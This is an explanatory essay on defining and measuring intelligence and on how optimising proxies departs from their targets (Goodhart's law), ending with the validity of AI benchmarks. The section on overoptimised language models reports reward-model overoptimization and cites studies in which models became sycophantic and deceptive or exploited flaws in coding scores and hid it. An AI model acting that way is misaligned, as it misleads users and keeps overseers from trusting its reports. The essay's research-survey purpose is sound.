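In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint describe exactly when the original result holds for a finite set of problems. Every problem in the set must be equally likely, and shuffling the contents of the drawers in any way must produce another problem in the set. They report that only a negligible share of possible sets meet the shuffling condition, and that the kinds of problem people face in practice probably don't. On a temperature map, for example, nearby places usually have similar temperatures, and shuffling the numbers would destroy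 that pattern.

Legg and Hutter therefore reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, which gives environments unequal weights. Hibbard considered finite environments that never return to an earlier state, and gave the same weight to all environments with the same number of states. He showed that every agent then gets the same score, because past events provide no information about future ones. So a useful measure of intelligence has to assume that the world contains patterns an agent can learn. Anyone who makes plans already assumes this, and it does not require a view about what is good.

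But each environment in the formula combines facts about what will happen with a rule about what earns a reward, and patterns in the world don't determine what that rule should be. An agent can learn from experience that a dropped cup will fall, but not whether it should earn its reward for catching the cup or for letting it smash.

### Prediction and steering

In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares center their account of intelligence on the division between **prediction** (anticipating what one will observe) and **steering** (bringing about some outcome).

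Predictions can be checked against what happens, but the scoring rule has to be chosen carefully. Suppose a forecaster believes there is an 80 per cent chance of rain, and her score is the probability she gave to whatever happened. If she reports her true belief, she can expect to score 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average. She can expect 0.8 if she claims to be certain of rain, so this rule encourages her to exaggerate.

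Yudkowsky and Soares recommend scoring the logarithm of the probability instead. Her honest forecast then scores about −0.50 on average, while a claim of 95 per cent averages about −0.64 and a claim of certainty risks an infinite penalty. They grant that other rules also encourage honesty. The logarithm also has the advantage of giving a forecast of rain and wind the same total whether one treats it as one question or two.

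Better forecasters with the same information will tend to agree more, because they are all trying to match the same events. People skilled at steering events need not agree, since two generals on opposite sides of a war may be equally good at their jobs while each tries to make the other lose. Yudkowsky and Soares connect this to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem: one can check a consistent agent's probabilities for accuracy, but its utility function is completely open.

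Leike and Hutter's paper gives some mathematical support for treating prediction and action differently. For an ideal predictor of computable sequences, changing the reference machine adds at most a constant number of errors. AIXI, which also chooses actions, has no such guarantee. A forecaster who wrongly expects sunshine still sees the rain and learns from it, but an agent that never opens a door because it expects harm never learns what was behind it.

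Scoring a prediction still requires someone to choose the question. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine training an AI to predict the next image from a webcam pointed at the sky. Suppose the camera points at a street instead, and the system earns a score for every pixel. Clouds might fill half the picture and a burglar's face only a few dozen pixels. A system that became slightly better at predicting clouds could outscore one that became much better at predicting burglars, even though the second would be more useful to a householder worried about burglary. A perfect system would predict both, but any real system has limited time and memory, and the choice of questions determines which improvements raise its score most.

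Yudkowsky and Soares partly allow for this when they say that there is only one kind of prediction to do "inside your setup". They also accept that good prediction requires steering, since a scientist has to decide which experiments to run. A narrower version of their distinction still holds. Once someone has chosen a question about the weather, the weather determines the right answer, but even a full description of a war doesn't determine which side ought to win.

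Steering can also be measured once someone names a destination. As Yudkowsky and Soares point out, an instructor can teach people to drive without knowing where they will want to go. An examiner can test a learner on a dozen routes and reasonably expect the skill to carry over to a thirteenth.

### Learning efficiently

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, rejects skill as a measure of intelligence. With enough built-in knowledge or practice, a system can become very good at a task and still fail when the task changes. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. The measure must account for what the system knew at the start (its "priors"), how much practice it had (its "experience"), and how much the new tasks differ from those it has already encountered.

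Suppose two people who have never played cards learn the same card game. One plays well after ten hands and the other needs a thousand. They may end up equally skilled, but on Chollet's definition the quick learner is more intelligent, at least if they also learn other unfamiliar games faster. A test of only their final skill would not detect this difference.

Legg and Hutter reject some other definitions based on efficiency. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they argue, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. But that argument is about computing resources, whereas Chollet's definition is about knowledge and practice. Legg and Hutter's own formula also favours fast learners, since an agent that is slow to work out what earns reward collects less of it.

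*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning, accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. An old doctor who learns slowly but diagnoses brilliantly is a difficult case for this definition, because most people would call her intelligent for her diagnoses.

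Chollet's definition applies only over a "scope of tasks", which someone has to choose. If one person learns languages quickly but struggles with maps, and another is the reverse, which of them is the more efficient learner depends on how many of the tasks involve maps. Chollet acknowledges that any measure of intelligence is tied to a scope, and says that researchers should compare general AI with human intelligence and give it similar starting knowledge. His scope therefore comes from what humans can do. That is sensible for people who want machines to help with human work, but the resulting measure doesn't meet Legg and Hutter's aim of favouring no species.

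### Competence without good goals

Many AI researchers want to separate competence from goals, even though it is hard to do so completely. One reason is the **orthogonality thesis**, named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which holds that, in principle, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If the official who methodically jails innocent people acquired a better memory and a sharper grasp of the law, he would jail more of them rather than become kinder.

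Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, makes a similar argument about moral knowledge. An AI system that learns about human society will also learn about laws and ethics, but this knowledge improves its model of the world without directly changing its goals. Hibbard compares such a system to people with antisocial personality disorder, who may know social norms well and use them to manipulate others.

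Some philosophers would answer that there are moral truths and that anyone who fully understood them would want to act on them. If they are right, a monstrous goal becomes impossible at some level of understanding. Clever and cruel people are evidence against this view, though its defenders can say that such people have not fully understood. Others reject the separation because they think that calling someone intelligent already involves a value judgement. The thesis is only about what is possible, and doesn't imply that every goal is equally likely in the systems people build.

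If the thesis is true, it also exposes a limit in Legg and Hutter's formula. Leike and Hutter describe a twin of AIXI that tries to collect as little reward as possible. Reversing the rewards turns either agent into the other, so the twin needs as much skill as AIXI, but it gets the lowest possible score. The father who left his daughter a stone to capture would score lower for the same reason. The formula allows an environment to set any goal, but agents get credit only if they adopt that goal. To measure the competence of an agent with its own aims, an assessor would first have to find out what those aims are.

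## How optimising a proxy separates it from its target

Suppose a hospital wants to hire nurses who do the job well, and everyone agrees on what that involves. It still has to choose among applicants using a test, which is only a proxy for their ability. How badly the test misleads the hospital depends on how hard people optimise the score and on why the score and the ability differ.

Manheim and Garrabrant sort the ways optimising a proxy can go wrong into four variants of Goodhart's law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. These have different causes, and some are much more harmful than others.

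### Four ways for a score and an ability to part

**Regressional** error comes from noise. Suppose an applicant's score is her ability plus luck. Ability and luck are independent, both follow the normal bell curve, both average zero, and both have the same variance. (A score of zero therefore means an average applicant.) If she scores 4, she is probably both good and lucky, and because the two vary equally, the best guess splits the 4 evenly between them. Her expected ability is 2. In general:

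expected ability = score × (variance of ability) ÷ (variance of ability + variance of luck)

If luck had only a third of the variance of ability, her expected ability would be 3.

Manheim and Garrabrant point out that every inexact measure unavoidably has this effect. It is also the mildest of the four variants. Someone who scores 3 on the same test has an expected ability of 1.5, so the hospital should still hire the applicant who scored 4, but expect less of her than her score suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which discusses Goodhart's law as a problem for AI, calls this variant the easiest to beat, since Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence) can correct for it.

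The correction can change who gets the job when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose another applicant scored 3 on a longer exam, where luck had only a quarter of the variance of ability. Her expected ability is 2.4, so she is a better choice than the applicant who scored 4 on the short test.

**Extremal** error appears when selection reaches scores outside the range where anyone checked the proxy. A school might find that, among children who read between 60 and 200 words a minute, the faster readers understand more. If it then looks for the fastest reader in the county, it may find a child who skims 900 words a minute and understands little. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a change in regime, because a different process produces the extreme scores.

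Extremal error can also occur when the process stays the same but someone fits too simple a formula to it. An employer might notice that each of the first five years of experience adds about the same amount of skill, draw a straight line through the data, and expect a worker with forty years to be far better than one with twenty. The true curve was flattening all along, but too slowly to show in the first five years.

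**Causal** error arises when someone changes the proxy instead of only selecting by it. Suppose children from homes with many books tend to read well, mostly because parents who enjoy reading buy books and also read to their children. An official who wants to find good readers can use the number of books at home as a rough guide. But if she sends a hundred books to every home that has few, reading may barely improve, and the number of books will no longer be much of a guide to who reads well.

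Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes the marks directly. Someone can also interfere at a step between understanding and the mark. Understanding maths helps a pupil finish the homework, and finished homework earns a good mark, so the mark reflects understanding until a parent starts doing the homework. Even honest teaching can weaken the link between two measures. Two tests may agree partly because some pupils have better exam technique. Once a teacher has trained the whole class in technique, that difference shrinks, and results on one test predict results on the other less well.

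**Adversarial** error requires another person with aims of their own. The Texarkana contractors, who were paid according to their pupils' scores, are an example of what Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward.

Someone can exploit a test without being rewarded by whoever sets it. A recruitment agency that knows a hospital hires by test score could search its files for clients who earn it a high fee and also do better in tests than on wards. If it sends only those people, the hospital will hire many of them without anyone having cheated.

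The four variants often occur together, and the same act can count as different variants depending on whether the person who commits it is also the one relying on the proxy. A teacher who alters marks makes a causal error if she is relying on them herself, but an adversarial one if the ministry is. Regressional error differs from the rest because, at least with normally distributed noise, it only makes the target improve less than the proxy suggests. Proxy failure, where the target falls, must have another cause, and limited resources are a common one.

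### What happens to whatever the proxy omits

A school has thirty lessons a week and cares about six subjects, but the exam covers only maths and reading. A head teacher who considers only exam marks will cut art, music, sport and science to the legal minimum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version of this. Their model has four parts:

- The state of the world is a list of features, each with a lower bound.
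- A person values every feature, so that more of one is always better if the rest stay the same.
- Resources are limited, and raising any feature uses some of them up.
- A machine gradually changes the state to maximise a proxy, which rises with some of the features and ignores the others.

The theorem is that if the machine's changes settle on a final state, every feature missing from the proxy is at its lower bound in that state.

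The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the optimisation has finished, but one omitted feature, such as art, is still above its minimum. Reducing art slightly would free some resources without changing the proxy, which doesn't include art. Using those resources for maths would then raise the proxy, so the optimisation cannot have finished. The same argument applies to every other omitted feature.

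The proof depends on the features competing for resources. If sport helped children concentrate in maths, cutting it might lower the marks, and even a head teacher who cared only about marks would keep some of it.

The proof doesn't require the person to value the features in the proxy, so, as Neth points out, the theorem also covers proxies that are merely correlated with the target, as attendance is with education. If raising attendance takes money that would otherwise pay for teaching, fully optimising attendance drives teaching to its minimum, even if the schools with the best attendance used to teach best.

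Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommendation website whose designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users have limited attention, which the model represents by requiring that the squares of the four amounts add up to no more than 100. The designer's best option is 5 of each, a total of 20. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, and no amount can fall below zero, the site ends up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, a total of about 14.1. In the simulation, true utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell. The designer ended up worse off than at the start, whichever pair of features the proxy contained.

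How bad it is for a feature to be at its minimum depends on how much the omitted features matter and how far they can fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that such a state could even be the best one available, so they looked for a condition that would guarantee harm.

### One proxy, two starting points

Neth tests that condition on an example small enough to work by hand. It has two features, *x* and *y*. Neth suggests happiness and beauty, but they could equally be a pianist's accuracy, which software can score, and her expression, which it can't. Her true skill is *x* + *y*, and the proxy is *x* alone. Neither can fall below zero, and her practice time limits both:

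2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20

Each extra point of accuracy or expression takes twice as much practice as the point before. The best she can do is about 3.32 points of each, for a total of 6.64.

Suppose she starts with 3 of each, a total of 6, and practises only to raise the software's score. She has a little spare time, so at first she can improve her accuracy without losing expression. After that, she can only become more accurate by losing expression.

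| Expression (*y*) | Highest possible accuracy (*x*) | True skill (*x* + *y*) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

The software gives her a higher score at every step, but her true skill ends well below where it began. Giving up the first point of expression raises her accuracy by 0.42 points, while giving up the last raises it by only 0.08.

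If she starts with 2 of each, she ends in the same place, but 4.25 is slightly better than the 4 she had before. The proxy and the limit on her practice are the same in both cases. (She would have done better still to stop when she had 4 of accuracy and 2 of expression.)

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition is **compactness**. It concerns the set of all states that the available resources allow and that reach at least a given level of true utility, ignoring the lower bounds on features. For every such level, the set must include its boundary and not extend without limit in any direction. Moving far enough in any direction therefore leads to a state that requires too many resources or falls below the given level of utility. The condition tends to hold when each further unit of a feature adds less value or uses more resources than the last.

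If compactness holds and some omitted feature can fall far enough, optimising an incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility below any given level, however low. Among the feasible states that reach a given level, compactness guarantees that one has the highest proxy score. From that state, the machine can still raise the score by reducing an omitted feature and using the freed resources to increase a measured one. The new state scores higher than every state that reaches the given level, so its true utility must be below that level.

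Neth objects first that the result depends on how far the omitted features can fall. The pianist's example satisfies compactness, yet if she starts with 2 of each feature she ends up better off, because her expression can't go below zero. Neth also objects that compactness excludes every utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. If we rescale the pianist's skill to lie between 0 and 1 without changing the ranking of performances, every feasible state scores at least 0. Without the lower bounds on features, the set of those states is unbounded, so compactness fails, even though practice would still take her from the same good state to the same bad one.

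Neth therefore proposes two other conditions. **Minimal Balance** holds if every state with the highest possible true utility has at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then can't lead to a best state, because it drives every omitted feature to its minimum. The pianist example meets this condition wherever she starts, since her best state includes 3.32 of expression.

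**Actual Balance** holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum now and every possible state with that feature at its minimum would be worse than the present one. It holds if the pianist has 3 of each, but not if she has 2 of each, because the best she can do with no expression is 4.25. When it holds, fully optimising the proxy leaves her worse off than doing nothing.

Neither condition requires exact numbers for how good each state is. Minimal Balance only requires knowing which states are best, and Actual Balance only requires a ranking, so both still hold under the rescaling that breaks compactness. Neth finds Actual Balance plausible because the things people fail to measure often matter a lot and are not already at their lowest level. That is persuasive for a decent school, but less so for one where children learn almost nothing and drilling them for the exam might be an improvement.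 Neth also stresses that these are long-run results, which don't show how quickly the harm occurs, so a head teacher who moves two lessons from art to maths and then stops may never come close to it.

### How often the target falls in simulated worlds

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimising a proxy starts to work against its target in small artificial worlds. An agent crossed a grid, walked beside a cliff, or moved through a branching tree or a network with random connections. For each world, the researchers drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies, some close to the true reward and some far from it.

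The researchers then varied the optimisation pressure, from an agent that behaved almost at random to one that pursued the proxy almost perfectly. Across 30,400 data points, the true reward peaked and then fell as the pressure increased in 19.3 per cent of experiments. That percentage depends on how the researchers generated the worlds and rewards, so it isn't an estimate of how often proxies fail in practice, where people choose them for a reason.

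Karwowski and colleagues also give a geometric explanation. In this picture, every possible way of behaving is a point in a room with straight walls. The true reward increases towards the east, and the proxy increases towards the north-east. An agent that starts in the middle and walks north-east also gets further east, so at first both rewards rise. Then it meets a wall that runs from south-south-east to north-north-west. The only way to keep raising the proxy is to follow the wall north-north-west, which takes the agent slowly back west.

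With a better proxy, pointing only 15 degrees north of east, the agent would have followed the same wall in the other direction, towards the south-south-east, and kept moving east. This is why close proxies fail less often than distant ones. As the agent continues, it meets more walls, and each may turn it away from the target. Later walls are also more dangerous because they are closer to perpendicular to the proxy's direction.

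### Overoptimised language models

The best-known measurements of this rise and fall come from language models, which developers often train on human preferences in two stages. They first train a separate **reward model** to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. The reward model's score is a proxy for what people want.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) wanted to measure how far a proxy diverges from its target, but asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much. They used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of people. They then trained proxy reward models, most of them far smaller, on the gold model's comparisons of 100,000 pairs of answers. Because the gold model could score any answer, they could track the proxy and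 target scores together.

They applied pressure in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, called best-of-*n*, generates *n* answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods the gold score rose, reached a peak and then fell while the proxy score was still rising. For best-of-*n*, the gold score followed a simple curve:

gold score = *d* × (α − β × *d*)

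Here *d* measures how far the choice of answers has moved from what the original model would have produced. The early gains depend on α, and β determines how fast they shrink. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gold score would peak at 1.25 when *d* was 2.5 and return to zero when *d* was 5. Gao and colleagues settled on the formula after seeing results for *n* up to 1,000, then used it to predict results for *n* up to 60,000, so the formula has better support than a curve fitted afterwards.

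Larger reward models and more training comparisons both gave higher gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation because it was better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting point.

The falling curves also rule out normally distributed noise as the only explanation. In the nursing example, which has this kind of noise, expected ability always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise had a different distribution or another of Manheim and Garrabrant's variants was involved.

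These experiments used models from the GPT-3 family, which are now several generations old, and used a model in place of people. Later studies examine how models behave in use. Neth cites studies from 2024 and 2025 in which language models became sycophantic and deceptive because users responded well to that behaviour, and another in which models exploited flaws in the scoring of coding problems and hid this.

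### Why rare, large errors matter most

Two tests with the same average error can give very different results when people select only the highest scorers. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) showed that much depends on the tail of the errors, meaning how quickly errors become less likely as they get larger.

Suppose half of a firm's applicants are able, with a true value of 1, and half are not, with a true value of 0. Each applicant's test score is their true value plus an error that is always positive and averages one-sixth. In one version of the test, the chance of an error greater than *x* shrinks exponentially, as e^(−6*x*). In the other, it follows a power law, (0.1/*x*)^2.5 for any *x* above 0.1, so very large errors are rare but much more common than in the first version. The firm hires everyone who scores above a pass mark.

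| Pass mark | Able share of those hired, exponential errors | Able share of those hired, power-law errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 1.1 | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 85% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 67% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 51% |

A pass mark of 1.1 works almost perfectly with either test. Raising it further achieves nothing if the errors are exponential, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call a weak Goodhart's law, and does harm if they follow a power law, which they call a strong one. To reach a pass mark of 100, an able applicant needs an error of 99 and the others need an error of 100. Under a power law those two errors are almost equally likely, so the firm would be hiring almost at random.

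The score also becomes misleading among the people who pass. With a pass mark of 4 and power-law errors, the able applicants who pass have an average score of 6, while the less able ones average about 6.7. The less able applicants needed a larger error to pass, and under a power law, the larger the error needed, the further people tend to overshoot the pass mark. If errors follow a bell curve instead, raising the pass mark keeps increasing the average ability of those who pass, although the score gradually becomes less useful for ranking them.

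A high correlation between test and target may not make it safe to select only the top scorers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that, with thick-tailed errors and a correlation of 0.9, selecting more narrowly than the top 49 per cent can be counterproductive. By the same rule of thumb, safely selecting the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule suits cases in which true values lie within a fixed range, and can be far too pessimistic in others. In one of their examples, true values and errors both follow power laws, but the errors have the thicker tail. By the rule, selection would become harmful at about one candidate in 256, but in this example it does so only at around one in four million.

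If the true values have a thicker tail than the errors, the proxy gets better as selection gets stricter. This might be true of a field in which a few people are hundreds of times as productive as the rest, where an extremely high score probably reflects exceptional talent.

All of this assumes that errors are independent of true values, and the outcome can be much worse when they aren't. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which errors average zero and have the same variance at every true value, but have the thickest tails where the true value is lowest. As selection on the score gets stricter, the expected true value then falls without limit. An investor who picks fund managers by last year's return could face a milder version of this problem if the most reckless managers produce both the largest gains and the largest losses. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formalises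 the law without assuming independence.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation service whose users gradually come to want whatever it has shown them. The designer's test underestimated how quickly this happens. Across 100,000 randomly generated versions, test scores and true performance correlated at 0.8. Yet the version with the best test score, 61,099, had a true performance of only 986, while another version's true performance was 56,539. They present this as suggestive rather than compelling because their model of a user is very simple, but it does show that the version with the best test score can perform terribly even when the overall correlation is good.

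### When pushing on a proxy is harmless or helpful

Sometimes the state that maximises the proxy also maximises the target. In another of Neth's examples, two features share a budget, *x* + *y* ≤ 5, true utility is *x* + 2*y*, and the proxy counts only *y*. Optimising the proxy leads to *y* = 5 and *x* = 0. The omitted feature is at its minimum, in line with the theorem, but utility is 10, the highest possible, because each unit of the budget adds more utility when spent on *y*.

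A proxy can also be useful for a while. In Karwowski and colleagues' model, an agent that starts away from the walls improves the true reward at first if the directions of the proxy and the target are less than a right angle apart. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a similar result for proxies built from the features that currently do the most good for the resources they use. If the machine doesn't waste resources, small increases in such a proxy also raise true utility. Those features may change as the work proceeds, so a proxy that suits a beginner may not suit her two years later.

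Measuring the target directly also has a cost, which can make a flawed proxy the better choice. If the pianist trains with the software until she has no expression left, she ends up about 2.4 points below her best possible skill. Neth's comparison implies that she would do better to hire a teacher who can judge her expression, as long as the teacher costs less than the equivalent of 2.4 points. But if she starts with 3 of each, she already has 6 points and could leave her playing as it is. The teacher can add at most 0.64 points, so at any higher price she should turn down both the teacher and the software.

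## What intelligence tests and AI benchmarks measure

Software that scores a pianist's accuracy measures something clear, but intelligence tests are harder to interpret. Suppose a woman who has never seen such a test and has had no coaching gets a high score, and nobody gains from the result. Whether her score is evidence of intelligence still depends on what the questions measure, and psychologists have argued about that for more than a century.

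### Boring's definition

In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), the American psychologist Edwin Boring observed that when many people take a test, their scores differ widely. People can't change their scores much by repeating the test, however hard they try, and the differences between them stay roughly the same on another test. The tests therefore seem to measure something fairly stable, which Boring called intelligence and defined as "what the tests test".

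A year earlier, the journalist Walter Lippmann (1922) warned in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* that because the results are numbers, people easily mistake an intelligence test for a measure like a ruler. People know how to isolate length, whether in soldiers or bricks, but Lippmann thought an intelligence test was a quite different sort of measure. Boring's definition avoids this difficulty, but taken literally it makes the score the target, as the Texarkana contractors did, so no test could ever be wrong. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) add in *Unsocial Intelligence* that the definition leaves out most of what people ordinarily mean by intelligence and keeps only the part that tests can measure.

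The philosopher Gökhan Akbay, in *Psychometric Intelligence Research*, argues that the field never escaped this circle. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon devised the first IQ test in 1905 to identify Paris schoolchildren who needed special classes. They had no theory of intelligence, so they wanted the scores to agree with outside judgements, such as teachers'. Thermometers also began without a reliable standard, and the earliest ones responded to air pressure as well as temperature. But better thermometers led to a better understanding of temperature, which led to better thermometers. Akbay grants that IQ tests have become more consistent and less biased, but thinks psychologists have not gained a comparable understanding of what the tests measure.

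A test can be useful without a theory behind it. IQ scores correlate with school marks, ratings at work and income, although researchers dispute how much these correlations show. If scores and job performance both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5, the higher scorer of two random applicants will do the job better about two times in three. With a correlation of 0.3, it is about six times in ten. Such a test could help an employer who hires hundreds of people, but a score is weak evidence about any one of them. Predicting school marks is also less impressive when a test's designers wanted it to agree with teachers.

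### Spearman's g

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman explained this by proposing that every test draws on one general factor, *g*, as well as on skills specific to that test.

Suppose many people take tests of vocabulary, puzzles and memory for digits. Vocabulary and puzzles correlate at 0.56, vocabulary and digits at 0.40, and puzzles and digits at 0.35. If g is the only thing the tests share, the correlation between any two equals the product of their **loadings**, which show how strongly each test depends on g. Loadings of 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for puzzles and 0.5 for digits fit all three correlations:

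0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40

0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35

Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variation in its scores that g accounts for. Here the shares are 64, 49 and 25 per cent, an average of 46. These figures are invented but realistic, since *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) reports that current research attributes up to nearly half of the variation in IQ scores to g.

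The calculation doesn't show that anything in the brain corresponds to g. Suppose people have a hundred small, unrelated skills. The vocabulary test uses 64 of them, the puzzles 49 and the digit test 25. Vocabulary and puzzles share 31 skills, vocabulary and digits 16, and puzzles and digits 12. If every skill matters equally, the correlations are 0.55, 0.40 and 0.34, almost the same as before, although nobody has any general ability. Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, raised a similar objection in 1916. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say that the statistics can show that a common cause is possible but can't rule out the alternatives.

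One response is to stop claiming that g causes anything and to use it as shorthand for how well someone does across a group of tests. It predicts just as well either way, but the distinction matters for improving people's abilities. A treatment that raised g would improve vocabulary, puzzle-solving and memory together if g is a cause, but if g is only a summary, there may be nothing to treat except the separate skills. A summary also depends on which tests go into it, and researchers have long worried that g may differ between sets of tests.

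### How to check a test of something nobody can see

An airline can check an aptitude test for pilots by correlating the scores with an independent measure of how well the pilots later fly. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes this as the familiar way to validate a test. But no single outcome shows how intelligent or anxious someone is. A committee of the American Psychological Association, which was deciding what testers should investigate before publishing a test, therefore needed another kind of evidence. It used the term **construct validity** for the degree to which a test measures the concept it claims to measure.

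Two checks are central to construct validity. Tests of the same ability should agree (**convergent validity**), and tests of different abilities should agree less (**discriminant validity**). Donald Campbell, the psychologist behind Campbell's law, helped develop both checks in 1959. Kearns (2025) applies them to mathematics in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. A language model that does well on one maths benchmark should tend to do well on another. But if maths scores predict history trivia scores equally well, the benchmarks provide no evidence of a distinct mathematical ability.

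Testers also have to ask why two tests agree. A multiple-choice chemistry test and a multiple-choice law test might rank people similarly because people who are good at eliminating silly answers do well on both.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how carefully researchers connect benchmarks for language models to the abilities they are supposed to measure. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 papers from major AI conferences between 2018 and 2024 to 2,189, and screening by a language model left 522. A team of 29 experts read those and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

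About 78 per cent of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions contested. So only about two in five papers gave a widely accepted definition. For many of the others, such as benchmarks of "harmlessness", researchers face a specification problem before they write any questions.

The reviewers also found that fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16 per cent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Just over half of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

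GSM8K, one of the better benchmarks, consists of school maths word problems. Bean and colleagues consider it a generally valid test of whether models can solve them. But solving them takes reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as reasoning, so a model might fail because it misread a sentence. A high score is good evidence that a model can solve such problems, but weaker evidence that it can reason about, say, a contract.

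These percentages depend partly on the reviewers' judgement. On the 46 papers that had two reviewers, their agreement was only moderate. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, some of which are influential.

### Whether benchmarks measure different abilities

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran the two validity checks on actual scores. They gave 56 benchmarks to 53 language models and grouped the benchmarks by what each was meant to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias. They then compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. Their main analysis covers 48 benchmarks. It excludes four that barely distinguished between models and four that gave unreliable rankings when models put answers in the wrong format.

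In a study by Desai and colleagues, results on reasoning benchmarks agreed with one another, but they often agreed just as well with results on knowledge benchmarks. Of the four capabilities studied, only summarisation was distinct from the others. The researchers also tried to predict which questions each model would get right, assuming either that one ability underlay both benchmarks in a pair or that each benchmark had its own. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, assuming separate abilities for a reasoning and a knowledge benchmark improved the predictions by only 0.011 on average. The improvement was slightly larger, 0.016, when both benchmarks tested reasoning.

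The method can detect a difference when there is one. Some benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and others test whether it wrongly refuses harmless ones. Using separate abilities to predict results for pairs of these benchmarks improved the predictions by 0.062.

Even so, reasoning and knowledge may be different abilities in these models. Among children aged four to fourteen, taller children know more words because height and vocabulary both increase with age. Reasoning and knowledge scores may similarly rise together because larger models tend to do better at most tasks. The open models in the study ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of this general ability.

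Kearns, who also worked on the review of 445 benchmarks, tried to account for model size using the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks, including detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 once he removed the part of each score that size could predict, so size explains some of the agreement between tasks but leaves much of it unexplained.

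Standard factor analysis of the same scores produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 per cent of the variation the tasks shared. Ilić and Gignac had earlier analysed 591 models from the same leaderboard and found a similar factor, which they named "Artificial General Ability", by analogy with g. Kearns argues that it mostly reflects the models' size. In his own statistical model, which includes size and lets scores rise along an S-shaped curve, three main factors replace the dominant one, accounting for 41, 36 and 14 per cent.

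This doesn't quite establish his point. A version with the curve but without size gave almost the same split, 41, 37 and 14 per cent, so the curve, rather than size, seems to have broken up the factor. Kearns's model predicted scores on unseen tasks better on average than an existing method, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even if the general factor follows size closely, it could still be a real ability that larger models have more of. The dispute over whether g is a cause or a summary has reappeared, although researchers studying machines can at least build a larger model and see what improves.

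### When the format matters more than the subject

Desai and colleagues found a clearer problem when they compared how the benchmarks were scored. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared answer format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. When they grouped the benchmarks only by whether a language model marked the answers, a shared subject no longer predicted similar rankings at all.

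A benchmark's questions can also make it measure the wrong thing. BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, includes a question that says Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that relies on stereotypes may answer "John", but so may one that reasons badly. Models' rankings by accuracy on BBQ were closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to their rankings on other bias benchmarks. A developer could therefore raise a model's BBQ score by making the model better at logic, without making it less biased.

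Many of the safety benchmarks that shared a label, such as "bias", agreed only weakly with one another. Some may be bad tests, but their designers may also have meant different things by the label. One designer might test for insulting language and another for unequal treatment of job applicants, and a model could do well on one test and badly on the other. Desai and colleagues say that without a precise account of the concept, it is hard to tell whether a benchmark measures it poorly or the designers disagree about what to measure.

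### Exams designed for people

The written bar exam that most American states require for practising law might be a reasonable proxy for legal competence in people and a poor one in language models, even if no model had ever seen its questions. The exam doesn't test whether a graduate can notice that a client is leaving something out, or remember days later what the client said. This omission matters little for people, because those who can pass the exam can usually do these things as well, but a language model could pass without these skills.

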